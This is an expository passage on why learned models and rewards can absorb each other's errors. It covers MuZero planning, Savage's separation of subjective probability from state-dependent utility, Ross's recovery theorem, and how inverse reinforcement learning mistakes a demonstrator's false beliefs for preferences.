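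Even for MuZero's own policy, the model predicted rewards accurately only over short stretches, and the error grew over 5 to 10 steps. It did worse for other policies. When Jinke He and colleagues had the model evaluate every possible sequence of 4 or 8 actions, its errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in pole balancing and moon landing but smaller in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. A model with such errors may not rate a better policy higher when the search reaches it.

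They then ran the planner without the network's suggested moves and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in moon landing and Breakout, and in pole balancing it did much worse than with the true dynamics. The suggested moves normally keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate. The complete MuZero system, with these parts in place, played substantially better with planning than without it.

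Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into images. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row, the images stayed fairly accurate over long predictions. In three Atari games, they stayed accurate for only about five steps, the length used in training. The Gomoku search also reached impossible positions, for example by placing a stone on an occupied point or continuing after a win. Yet the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

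Searching more positions improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move, possibly because the value errors accumulated. Since the extra network also influenced training, these models may be somewhat better at images than an ordinary MuZero model.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's method can also learn wrong values when the model draws outcomes at random, even if the model is perfect. In the van example, the method would draw one outcome from the model and another from the real road, so it would often compare a modelled jam with a clear road. Over many motorway trips, this pushes the remaining costs for a jam and a clear road towards the average of 19, although they should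 be 40 and 5 respectively. MuZero's original model avoids this problem because it is deterministic. For random models, Voelcker and colleagues propose correcting the model's training and using a standard method to learn the values. Their corrected version of MuZero's method did better on simulated humanoid robots, but made less difference on simulated dogs.

### Training the model and the reward together

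If engineers train the model and the reward together on performance alone, either one can absorb the correction. For the van, let $c$ be the motorway's stage cost and $p$ the modelled chance of a jam. The planner's total for the motorway is $c + 5 + 35p$, and the true total is 29. The two totals match when $c = 10$ and $p = 0.4$, but also when $c = 17$ and $p = 0.2$, or when $c = 24$ and $p = 0$.

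The pair that training finds can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose training starts from a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.2, and takes small steps in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the software stores the probability as a fraction, training ends with a cost of 10.01 and a probability of almost exactly 0.4. If the software stores it as a percentage, training ends with a cost of 16.24 and a probability of 22.2 per cent. Both versions give 29, and in both the programmer has labelled the two numbers "cost" and "chance of a jam".

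In *QMDP-Net*, Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017) trained a network of this kind for simulated robots that don't know exactly where they are. The network has separate modules for movement, sensor readings and reward, and learns all of them from an expert's actions. Its built-in planner approximates by treating the robot's position as known after the next step. Karkus and colleagues say they want a good policy rather than a "correct" model, because a different model may compensate for the approximation.

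*Partially Observable Planning and Learning for Systems with Non-Uniform Dynamics* (2019) shows that, in a 10 by 10 grid, the movement module learned to give the action "move south" a 99 per cent chance of moving the robot one cell south, even if an obstacle is in the way. The movement module uses the same probabilities everywhere, while the reward module takes the map as input, so the planner has to rely on the reward to plan a route around a wall. A learned penalty for walking into walls could reflect a real cost of collisions, the movement module's failure to represent that walls block the way, or both. The paper also tests a network whose movement probabilities can depend on nearby obstacles, and that network learned that the robot can't pass through them.

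Joint training sometimes recovers both the expert's cost and the true dynamics, as *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) reports it did in many cases. But the researchers supplied the correct form of the dynamics, leaving only its parameters to be learned, and restricted the cost to a weighted distance from a goal. These restrictions leave far less room for errors in the cost and the dynamics to compensate for each other. *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2020) adds a penalty for wrong predictions of the next state, so that the model can't drift far from the data just to imitate the expert better.

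### Training the model on prediction alone

Engineers can also train the model first, without a reward signal. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, describe a range of methods, from models that only predict the environment to abstract models trained only to be useful for planning. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (2020) trains a predictive model of a cart that has to swing up a pole, using random pushes and the states that follow them. It then trains the cost function through the planner by imitation.

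With this order of training, the reward can't distort the model. If the van meets a jam on 400 of 1,000 motorway trips, the model's estimate is 0.4 whatever the costs are, and anyone can test it on new trips. However, a model with limited capacity may use that capacity to predict irrelevant details, such as the picture on a noisy television, an example Chelu and colleagues mention.

A reward tuned after the model is trained can still absorb whatever error remains, much as the retrained objective did in Singh's camera-image experiment. Zanon and colleagues' result on fitting the model separately relies on this, because the flexible cost function has to make up for the model's errors.

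Suppose the true chance of a jam is 0.6 in the rush hour and 0.2 at other times, with equally many trips in each period, but the model has room for only one number. The best fit is 0.4, and with the stated costs the van always takes the side streets, although the motorway is cheaper outside the rush hour. If the motorway's cost can vary by time of day, tuning it until the totals are right gives 17 in the rush hour and 3 otherwise. These differ from the stated cost of using the motorway, which is still 10 at any hour, even though the model is as accurate as it can be.

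## Why choices alone do not fix both beliefs and preferences

When engineers tune a motorway cost and a jam probability on performance alone, the van's results determine only the combined effect of the two. Decision theorists have the same difficulty with people. They would like to infer from someone's choices how likely the person thinks various events are and how much the person values the outcomes, but the choices depend only on the product of the two.

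Suppose an ice cream seller is offered two small bets on tomorrow's weather, and she likes them equally. One pays 20 dollars if it rains, and the other pays 30 dollars if it stays dry. Perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent and values a dollar equally in any weather, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. Or perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her on a wet day, when she sells nothing.

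| Her chance of rain | Value of a dollar if it rains | Value of a dollar if it is dry | Chance × value, rain | Chance × value, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The three rows are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same behaviour in every case observed. The shop's wrong forecast and inflated shortage cost matched the right pair for a single decision, but these rows match for every small bet on the weather, so offering her more of these bets doesn't help distinguish them.

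In general, let $p(s)$ be the probability a person gives to state $s$, and let $u(x,s)$ be the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. An act $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$. For any other probabilities $q$ that are positive in every state,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(f(s),s\big) = \sum_s q(s)\cdot\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u\big(f(s),s\big).$$

If $q$ doubles the probability of a state, halving the utility of every outcome in that state cancels the change, so the person ranks all acts as before.

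### Savage's convention

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) nevertheless derives probabilities from a person's ranking of all acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. If the ranking meets seven conditions, there is a utility function $u(x)$ and exactly one set of probabilities such that the person ranks acts by expected utility.

Whichever row of the table is true, the ice-cream seller can meet the two conditions that seem to exclude utilities that vary with the state. P3 requires that a person who prefers one outcome to another do so whichever event occurs, except for events the person treats as irrelevant. P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. The theorem leads to the first row because its utility function, $u(x)$, does not depend on the state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*,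 describes this as a convention that treats an act with the same outcome in every state as equally good in every state, and that no choice could refute.

Without the convention, choices reveal very little about a person's probabilities. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that one could assign the same probabilities to everybody who meets Savage's conditions and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utilities. Choices don't even show which events a person considers impossible, because someone who gives an event no chance bets just like someone who wouldn't care about money if it happened. Choices reveal more about preferences. Within each state that matters to the person, they fix the ranking of outcomes and the attitude to risk, but they don't fix how much the outcomes in one state matter compared with those in another.

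### The husband and the operation

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, raises the best-known objection to Savage's convention, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops the case. An operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon and she wants his professional opinion, so a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. If she lives, his utility equals the number of dollars he wins. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change how his utility depends on his winnings.

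Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of living, but would enjoy everything half as much without her. A dollar paid if she lives has an expected value to him of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a dollar paid if she dies has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A theorist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way would infer from his bets that he gives her a two-in-three chance. If he still gives her an even chance but nothing would matter to him after her death, the theorist would infer that he is certain she will live. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions in both cases, so they give the theorist no sign that the inference is wrong.

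If her death would make him more cautious, so that his utility became the square root of the dollars, the theorist would at least get a warning. If he thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of a perfect recovery and a 50 per cent chance of dying, then with a prize of 100 dollars, a bet on the perfect recovery is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of 9 dollars, the bet on recovery is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death 1.5. The event he prefers to bet on changes with the prize, which violates P4. In the remaining case, her death would make him want as little money as possible. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which violates P3.

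Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes incompletely. "Fifty dollars and my wife is alive" and "fifty dollars and my wife is dead" are different outcomes, and each can have the same value in every state. But the theorem then requires the husband to rank acts that leave his wife alive even in states where the operation kills her. Savage was willing to imagine such acts, and gave the example that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation.

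Baccelli objects that this adds impossible acts to the theory. It also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that illness changes how much people value money. The online essay *The Pointers Problem* points out that even the ordinary theorem uses every mapping from states to outcomes, many of which nobody could observe.

### Other routes to the same gap

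Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show why it is difficult to separate beliefs from preferences by finding an outcome that plainly has the same value in every state. Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on the state. Someone who bets in dollars as if the three states were equally likely will bet in yen as if their probabilities were about 41, 32 and 27 per cent, because a yen buys more dollars in the first state than in the third. For small bets, the person can meet Savage's conditions in both currencies, so we can't tell from the bets which currency, if either, has a constant value.

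Herman Rubin reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. As Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains, Rubin's 1987 paper starts from what a person would choose from each set of actions, including random mixtures of them. The axioms give a utility function $U_i$ for each known state $i$, but its scale is arbitrary, since $a_i U_i$ leads to the same choices for any positive $a_i$. When the state is unknown, the person maximizes a weighted sum,

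$$U = \sum_i w_i U_i, \qquad w_i = \pi_i a_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ would be the probability of the state, if the person has one. The axioms yield only the weights $w_i$, which need not even add up to one.

Rubin compared this to group decisions, where nobody can say how one member's utility scale relates to another's. In *Prior Bayes (2011)*, he dates the basic result to 1947. He didn't regard it as a defect, since a person can choose coherently without separating beliefs from preferences.

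Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics in the 1960s, doesn't separate states from outcomes at all. Every proposition has a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$, and its desirability is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the scale gives a necessary truth a desirability of zero, the following pair ranks all propositions just as $P$ and $D$ do:

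$$P'(X) = P(X)\big(1 + cD(X)\big), \qquad D'(X) = \frac{D(X)}{1 + cD(X)},$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + cD(X)$ positive. Suppose someone is waiting for a letter that will bring good news, with desirability 1, or bad news, with desirability −1, and thinks the two equally likely. With $c = 0.5$, the good news has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, and the bad news has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2.

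The product of probability and desirability is the same as before for every proposition. This allows less freedom than the ice-cream case, because a single number $c$ determines all the changes, but they can still alter which of two events the person considers more likely. The freedom disappears only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since $c$ must then be zero.

### Replies that add evidence

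Anscombe and Aumann (1963), in *A Definition of Subjective Probability*, use lotteries with known odds, such as bets on a roulette wheel, as prizes. If the ice-cream seller finds 50 dollars on a wet day as good as an even chance of 100 dollars on a wet day, the theorist learns about her attitude to risk in the rain, and similar choices reveal her attitude to risk in dry weather. But none of these choices compares a dollar in the rain with a dollar in dry weather, so Anscombe and Aumann still need the convention that utility is the same in every state. *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* also criticizes using such random devices, because Savage's theory was supposed to cover decisions in which thinking about these devices is unnatural.

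Karni and David Schmeidler proposed lotteries over the states themselves. The theorist asks the seller to imagine that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, so that her own view of the weather no longer matters, and to compare 20 dollars if it rains with 30 dollars if it is dry. If she is still indifferent, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her in the rain as in dry weather, and her original bets then imply that she thinks the real chance of rain is 50 per cent. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, a method that relies on one arbitrary imagined probability does not guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler's fuller method does, because it also compares lotteries with different chances of rain.

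For that, the seller has to say whether she prefers certain rain with 20 dollars to certain sunshine with 30. The husband has to compare "she lives and I get 100 dollars" with "she dies and I get nothing". These preferences are intelligible, but nobody can offer the choices. Baccelli argues that if the person has no influence on the events, any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. Even such a solution can't recover the probabilities of a husband to whom nothing would matter after his wife's death, though it does show that his indifference is the reason.

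If people can influence events, their actions provide more evidence about their beliefs and preferences. Karni's 2008 theory covers someone who may get the result of a blood test, then adopts a diet that lowers the risk of a heart attack and buys insurance. Karni looks for "constant utility bets", whose payments exactly make up for the direct effect of each state of health. Changing the chance of a heart attack doesn't make such a bet better or worse. The person's choices of diet and insurance can therefore reveal which bets have constant utility, while Savage's theory can only assume it.

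Suppose an observer doubles the probability of a heart attack relative to good health and halves the utility of a heart attack. The probabilities must still add up to one, so they have to be rescaled, and the scaling factor differs between someone on the diet and someone off it. One set of utilities therefore can't cancel the change for both. Methods that observe a person in several environments rely on a similar effect to help separate beliefs from preferences.

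But influence over events can also make it harder to infer beliefs from choices. Baccelli repeats Jacques Drèze's example of an archer who can win 100 dollars by missing the target. The archer may take the bet because missing on purpose is easy, in which case his choice reveals little about his aim. In *States and Eventualities* (2018), Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues argue that the usual theory tacitly assumes that the state doesn't depend on how an observer elicits the preferences, and that this limits what choices can show about beliefs. Karni's theory also still doesn't cover Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation.

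### Whether the convention does any harm

If all the rows in the table predict the same bets, one could simply use the first. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) provide some support for this in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* by showing that the rows still agree after new information. Suppose a barometer falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. If it falls today, the chance of rain goes from 0.6 to 0.86 in the first row and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the third. In both rows, a dollar in the rain now counts six times as much as a dollar in the dry.

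Karni, however, reports an insurance case in which the choice of probabilities matters. If clients can affect their own risks, an insurer using the wrong probabilities may describe a client's present preferences correctly but mispredict them after new information. The insurer may then offer a new policy that the client accepts but that no longer gives the client a reason to behave as the insurer intended.

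The convention can also mislead anyone who wants to use another person's beliefs. In an example of Baccelli's, a visitor asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she also thinks the win would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her, so she bets against the candidate. A visitor who infers her opinion from her bets will bet the same way and lose.

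The same problem arises if someone wants to combine the ice-cream seller's preferences with better beliefs. Suppose a friend knows that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and has to choose for her between 20 dollars if it rains and 30 dollars if it is dry. With the first row's values, the rain bet is worth 6 and the dry bet 21, so the friend should choose the dry bet. With the third row's values, they are worth 18 and 10.5, so the friend should choose the rain bet. The two rows always predict the same choices when she chooses for herself, but they predict different choices if she were better informed.

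### Beliefs and marginal utility in asset prices

Investors' beliefs and preferences combine in the same way in market prices. A security that pays one dollar in state $s$, and nothing otherwise, has the price

$$\text{price}(s) = \delta\, p(s)\, \frac{m(s)}{m_0},$$

where $\delta$ discounts the future, $p(s)$ is the probability investors give to the state, $m(s)$ is their marginal utility in that state (the value of one more dollar), and $m_0$ is their marginal utility now. If protection against a recession is expensive, investors may think a recession likely, or they may expect to need money badly if one comes.

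Economists often set marginal utility to 1 in every state and call the resulting figures risk-neutral probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler choose the same normalization for a single investor. It preserves Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse person will put some money into a risky asset if and only if its expected return exceeds the safe asset's return. But Karni and Schmeidler warn that these probabilities, which can change just because the investor becomes richer, need not represent beliefs.

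Stephen Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, showed that prices can separate the two factors under further assumptions. The economy moves among a finite number of states, with the same transition probabilities every period, and marginal utility depends only on the current state. If $f_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the price in state $i$ of a dollar in state $j$ is $p_{ij} = \delta f_{ij} m_j / m_i$. Since the probabilities from each state add up to one,

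$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{1}{m_j} = \delta\,\frac{1}{m_i} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If every state can eventually lead to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that these equations have only one positive solution, apart from the scale of $m$. The prices therefore determine $\delta$, the relative marginal utilities and the probabilities.

For example, let booms and slumps each continue with probability 0.8, let a dollar be worth 1.5 times as much in a slump, and let $\delta$ be 0.9. During a boom, a dollar to be paid if the boom continues costs 0.72, and one to be paid if a slump follows costs 0.27. During a slump, a dollar costs 0.12 if paid in a boom and 0.72 if paid in a slump. The only positive solution has $1/m$ equal to 1 in a boom and 2/3 in a slump, which recovers the correct ratio of 1.5 and then the correct probabilities. This requires the slump prices as well as the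 boom prices, and the slump prices help because Ross assumes that the same two marginal utilities apply at the start and the end of every move.

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) object to that assumption in *Misspecified Recovery*. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, there is no discounting, and each year changes income permanently. Each bad year therefore raises marginal utility by 20 per cent in all later years, and each good year lowers it by 20 per cent. A dollar in a good year then always costs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a dollar in a bad year 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Ross's equations have the solution $m = 1$ in both states, so the method absorbs all of the investors' aversion to risk into the recovered beliefs. It implies that they don't mind risk and expect a bad year with a probability of 60 per cent.

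Borovička and colleagues prove more generally that the method recovers probabilities that include an adjustment for long-term risk. These probabilities match investors' beliefs only if marginal utility has no permanent random component. Many models that economists use to explain asset prices have such a component, and it is large enough to matter.

### Is there a fact about which half is belief?

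Karni treats beliefs as measurable psychological phenomena. On this view, at most one row of the ice-cream table is true, and the seller's bets are too little evidence to identify it. Someone who thinks that beliefs and preferences are only ways of summarizing choices would say that the rows describe the same facts, as metres and feet describe the same length. But then there would be no fact about what a better-informed seller would choose in the friend's problem, which is hard to accept. *The Pointers Problem* takes an intermediate position, accepting that beliefs and values matter but doubting that one can separate them sharply.

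Using what people say as further evidence raises a similar problem, as Donald Davidson pointed out. What someone says depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so an interpreter who knows neither can explain the same sentence with different combinations of the two. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson proposed a principle of charity, which tells interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Holding beliefs roughly fixed in this way lets interpreters work out the meanings.

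David Lewis's paper of the same title (1974) applies charity to desires too. The interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that a person ought to have, given their evidence and upbringing. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis adds that some desires are too strange to attribute without special reason, such as a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. If it rains on half the days where the ice-cream seller works, Lewis's principle favours the second row, because a belief of 50 per cent fits her evidence and it is reasonable for her to value money more on days when she sells nothing.

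Richard Grandy (1973), in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief*, argues that interpreters should not aim to maximize the number of true beliefs they attribute to someone. In his example, a guest at a party says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man in view is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass, but a philosopher in the garden has a real martini. Under the principle of charity, we would interpret the guest as speaking truly about the man in the garden, whom he has never seen. Grandy thinks it far more plausible that the guest is wrong about the man in front of him. He proposes attributing the beliefs and desires we would expect a human being to have in the guest's position, including understandable mistakes. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, also argue that interpreters should be ready to find people irrational when experiments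 explain how they go wrong.

These criticisms matter most when the person is mistaken. Suppose the seller has heard a bad forecast on the radio, believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent, and values a dollar equally in any weather. An interpreter who assumes her beliefs are accurate will use the true chance of 50 per cent and conclude that she values money more in the rain. Lewis's and Grandy's principles can prevent this mistake, but only if the interpreter knows about the forecast she heard.

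## How a demonstrator's false beliefs end up in the inferred reward

Someone who assumes the ice-cream seller's forecast is accurate will mistake her false belief for a preference. Programs that learn rewards from behaviour can make the same mistake, and in their case we can calculate its size.

A commuter can drive to work on a back road, which takes 20 minutes, or on the main road, which takes 30. She believes the back road takes 40 minutes, so she takes the main road every day. A program watches her to learn what she wants. It has the correct time for each road and assumes that she knows these times too. Because the route she chooses takes 10 minutes longer, the program infers that she dislikes the back road.

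Her daily choice shows only that the dislike is worth more than 10 minutes. To measure it, the program needs data on when she would switch. Suppose a sign shows the main road's travel time each morning, and she takes the back road only when that time is more than 40 minutes. The program then infers that 20 minutes on the back road are as bad for her as 40 on the main road, so the dislike is worth 20 minutes. But she only wants to get to work quickly, and the 20 minutes are the error in her belief about how long the back road takes. Her first trip on the back road would probably correct the error, but people who avoid a road can stay wrong about it for years.

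### The absorbed term with the roles exchanged

The same calculation works for any Markov decision process. Let $R$ be the demonstrator's reward and $\tilde P$ the transition probabilities she believes in. Let $\tilde V$ be her own optimal value function under those beliefs. She values an action at

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[\tilde V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

The learner assumes that she believes $P$. It looks for a reward $\hat R$ with which someone who believes $P$ would value every action as she does, so that $\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\tilde V(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde Q(s,a)$. Solving for $\hat R$ gives

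$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[\tilde V(s') \mid s,a\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\tilde V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

With this reward, $\tilde V$ also solves the Bellman equation under $P$, so a person with the reward $\hat R$ and the belief $P$ would behave exactly like the demonstrator. Adding any potential-shaping term averaged under $P$ to $\hat R$ would leave that person's behavior unchanged, so the learner may return one of those rewards instead. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, even more rewards fit the behavior, just as any dislike above 10 minutes fits the commuter's daily choice.

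This is Gros and Zanon's altered cost, with the demonstrator's beliefs in place of the true dynamics and the learner's assumption in place of the planner's model. After the commuter chooses a road, each remaining minute to work is worth −1. She believes the back road leaves her 40 minutes from work and the learner assumes 20, so the distortion for that road is −40 − (−20) = −20. For the main road it is zero.

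The distortion comes from the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so it can occur even when the demonstrator is right and the learner is wrong. If she knows that a bridge has closed but the learner's map still shows it open, the learner will infer that she dislikes the bridge. The distortion also depends on what she values, so a false belief can change the inferred reward a lot if it concerns something she cares about, but has no effect if it concerns something that makes no difference to her.

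Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give one reason for learning a person's reward instead of copying their behaviour: a machine may have to do better than the person. The inferred reward prevents that here. A route planner with the correct times and this reward would count the back road as 40 minutes, 20 for the drive and 20 for the inferred penalty, and would send the commuter down the main road, just as if it had copied her.

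### What behaviour leaves open

The learner could have assumed any other belief and found a reward to go with it. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, the reward

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. It fits any behaviour in which every action has some chance. Take a demonstrator who chooses in the softened way that Rawat and Rust assume, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's value. With this reward, the softened value of every state is $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$. The future then adds nothing to the value of any action, and choosing by the reward alone gives back $\pi$, whatever the person believes about the dynamics.

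In suitable units, $\log \pi$ is the softened advantage, so this reward is the counterpart of using the advantage as a planner's cost. The other rewards that fit the behaviour are

$$R'(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + W(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}\big[W(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

for any belief $P'$ and any function $W$ of the state. The demonstrator's true reward has $P' = \tilde P$ and $W = \tilde V$. Replacing $\tilde P$ with $P$ gives the distorted reward $\hat R$. Behaviour determines only the first term.

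A demonstrator's behaviour provides too little information to determine all the unknowns. Suppose there are 10 states and 3 actions. The policy consists of 20 independent numbers, two for each state, since the three action probabilities in a state add up to one. Rawat and Rust count $1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$ parameters for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, which gives 321 here. A stricter count, which includes a reward for every state and action and requires belief probabilities to add up to one, gives 301. Either way, there are about 15 unknowns for each independent number in the policy, and most of them are beliefs.

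Economists usually remove the beliefs from the list by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities. They can then estimate these probabilities from records of what followed each action, and they often treat the discount factor as known. In the example, that leaves 30 rewards to infer from 20 numbers. If one reward in each state is known, only 20 remain to be inferred.

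Rawat and Rust warn that this last assumption, if wrong, can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The commuter's behaviour, together with the true travel times, shows only that the back road is worth 20 minutes less to her than the main road. A researcher who assumes she has no feelings about the main road will infer that she dislikes the back road, while to one who assumes she has no feelings about the back road, she will seem to enjoy the main road, perhaps for its scenery. Both conclusions are wrong, because the error is in the assumption about her beliefs.

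Rational expectations are more plausible for a road someone drives every day than for one she never uses. Where the reward is obvious, researchers can assume it and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what the players believed about where to serve. The study also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

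### Planners, rewards and Occam's razor

People's actions may not serve their wants for many reasons, including false beliefs, forgetfulness, short-sightedness and the biases that psychologists study. Armstrong and Mindermann combine all of these in a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy, and that includes the person's model of the world. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help.

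Four pairs that are compatible with the commuter's daily choice lead to quite different advice:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Best route for someone who wants this |
|---|---|---|
| A quick drive | Sensibly, but she thinks the back road takes 40 minutes | Back road |
| A quick drive, but she dislikes the back road | Sensibly, with the correct times | Main road |
| A slow drive | She picks the option that serves her want worst, and thinks the back road takes 40 minutes | The longest detour |
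| Nothing in particular | From habit | Any |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. This holds because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

The possible harm is large. A policy's regret under a reward is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and let $R'$ be a reward under which the best policy earns $M$ more than the worst. The assistant's policy earns some amount in between. Under $-R'$ the worst policy becomes the best, so the assistant's regrets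 under $R'$ and $-R'$ add up to $M$. At least one of them is therefore $M/2$ or more, and the person's behaviour doesn't rule out either reward.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any compatible pair yields the policy when one applies the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs need hardly any more code than the policy:

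- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It presumably has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Even if the reasonable pair were simple, reversing both the planner and the reward would give a pair of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. It is possible to invent a language in which the reasonable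 pair has the shortest description, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider such languages contrived.

Critics have replied that the same argument would show that physicists can't discover laws, which nobody believes. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but by the argument's reasoning, a "law" that produces the same history from any starting point would be almost as simple. If people's brains keep wants and beliefs apart, the shortest program for their behaviour may do so too, and one could look for the division there. This reply depends on whether people contain anything like a reward that they try to maximize, which some of those who discuss the argument doubt.

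Inferring preferences also differs from physics in a practical way. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one to make them. But whether the commuter wants a quick drive or a slow one matters a great deal to someone who wants to help her, even if both accounts predict every trip she takes.

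Another possible reply is that evolution gave people planners that were efficient in their ancestors' environments, which would make some planners more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't derive from behaviour alone. A learner would need similar assumptions.

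Such assumptions easily rule out the commuter who wants a slow drive and chooses badly. They help less with the first two rows of the table, because both describe a sensible person and each adds a single number to the simplest account of her, either a wrong travel time or a dislike. Simplicity and common sense aren't enough to choose between these two rows, so we need more evidence.

### How much a small error about beliefs can matter

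Most learners assume a single planner rather than considering every possible one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward leads to the wrong behaviour. They call an assumption robust to an error if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter version requires the two rewards to rank all policies the same way.

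The Boltzmann assumption is robust to many errors about how noisily people choose. As long as a person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. If only the noise parameter $\beta$ is wrong, the inferred reward also ranks all policies correctly. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any error.

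Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learner is not robust to any difference, however small, between the transition probabilities it assumes and those the person believes in. The result holds for any assumption about behaviour under which people act the same after S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular next states but keeps each action's average reward the same. This covers optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice and most other standard assumptions, because people who care only about average reward would not react to the change. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

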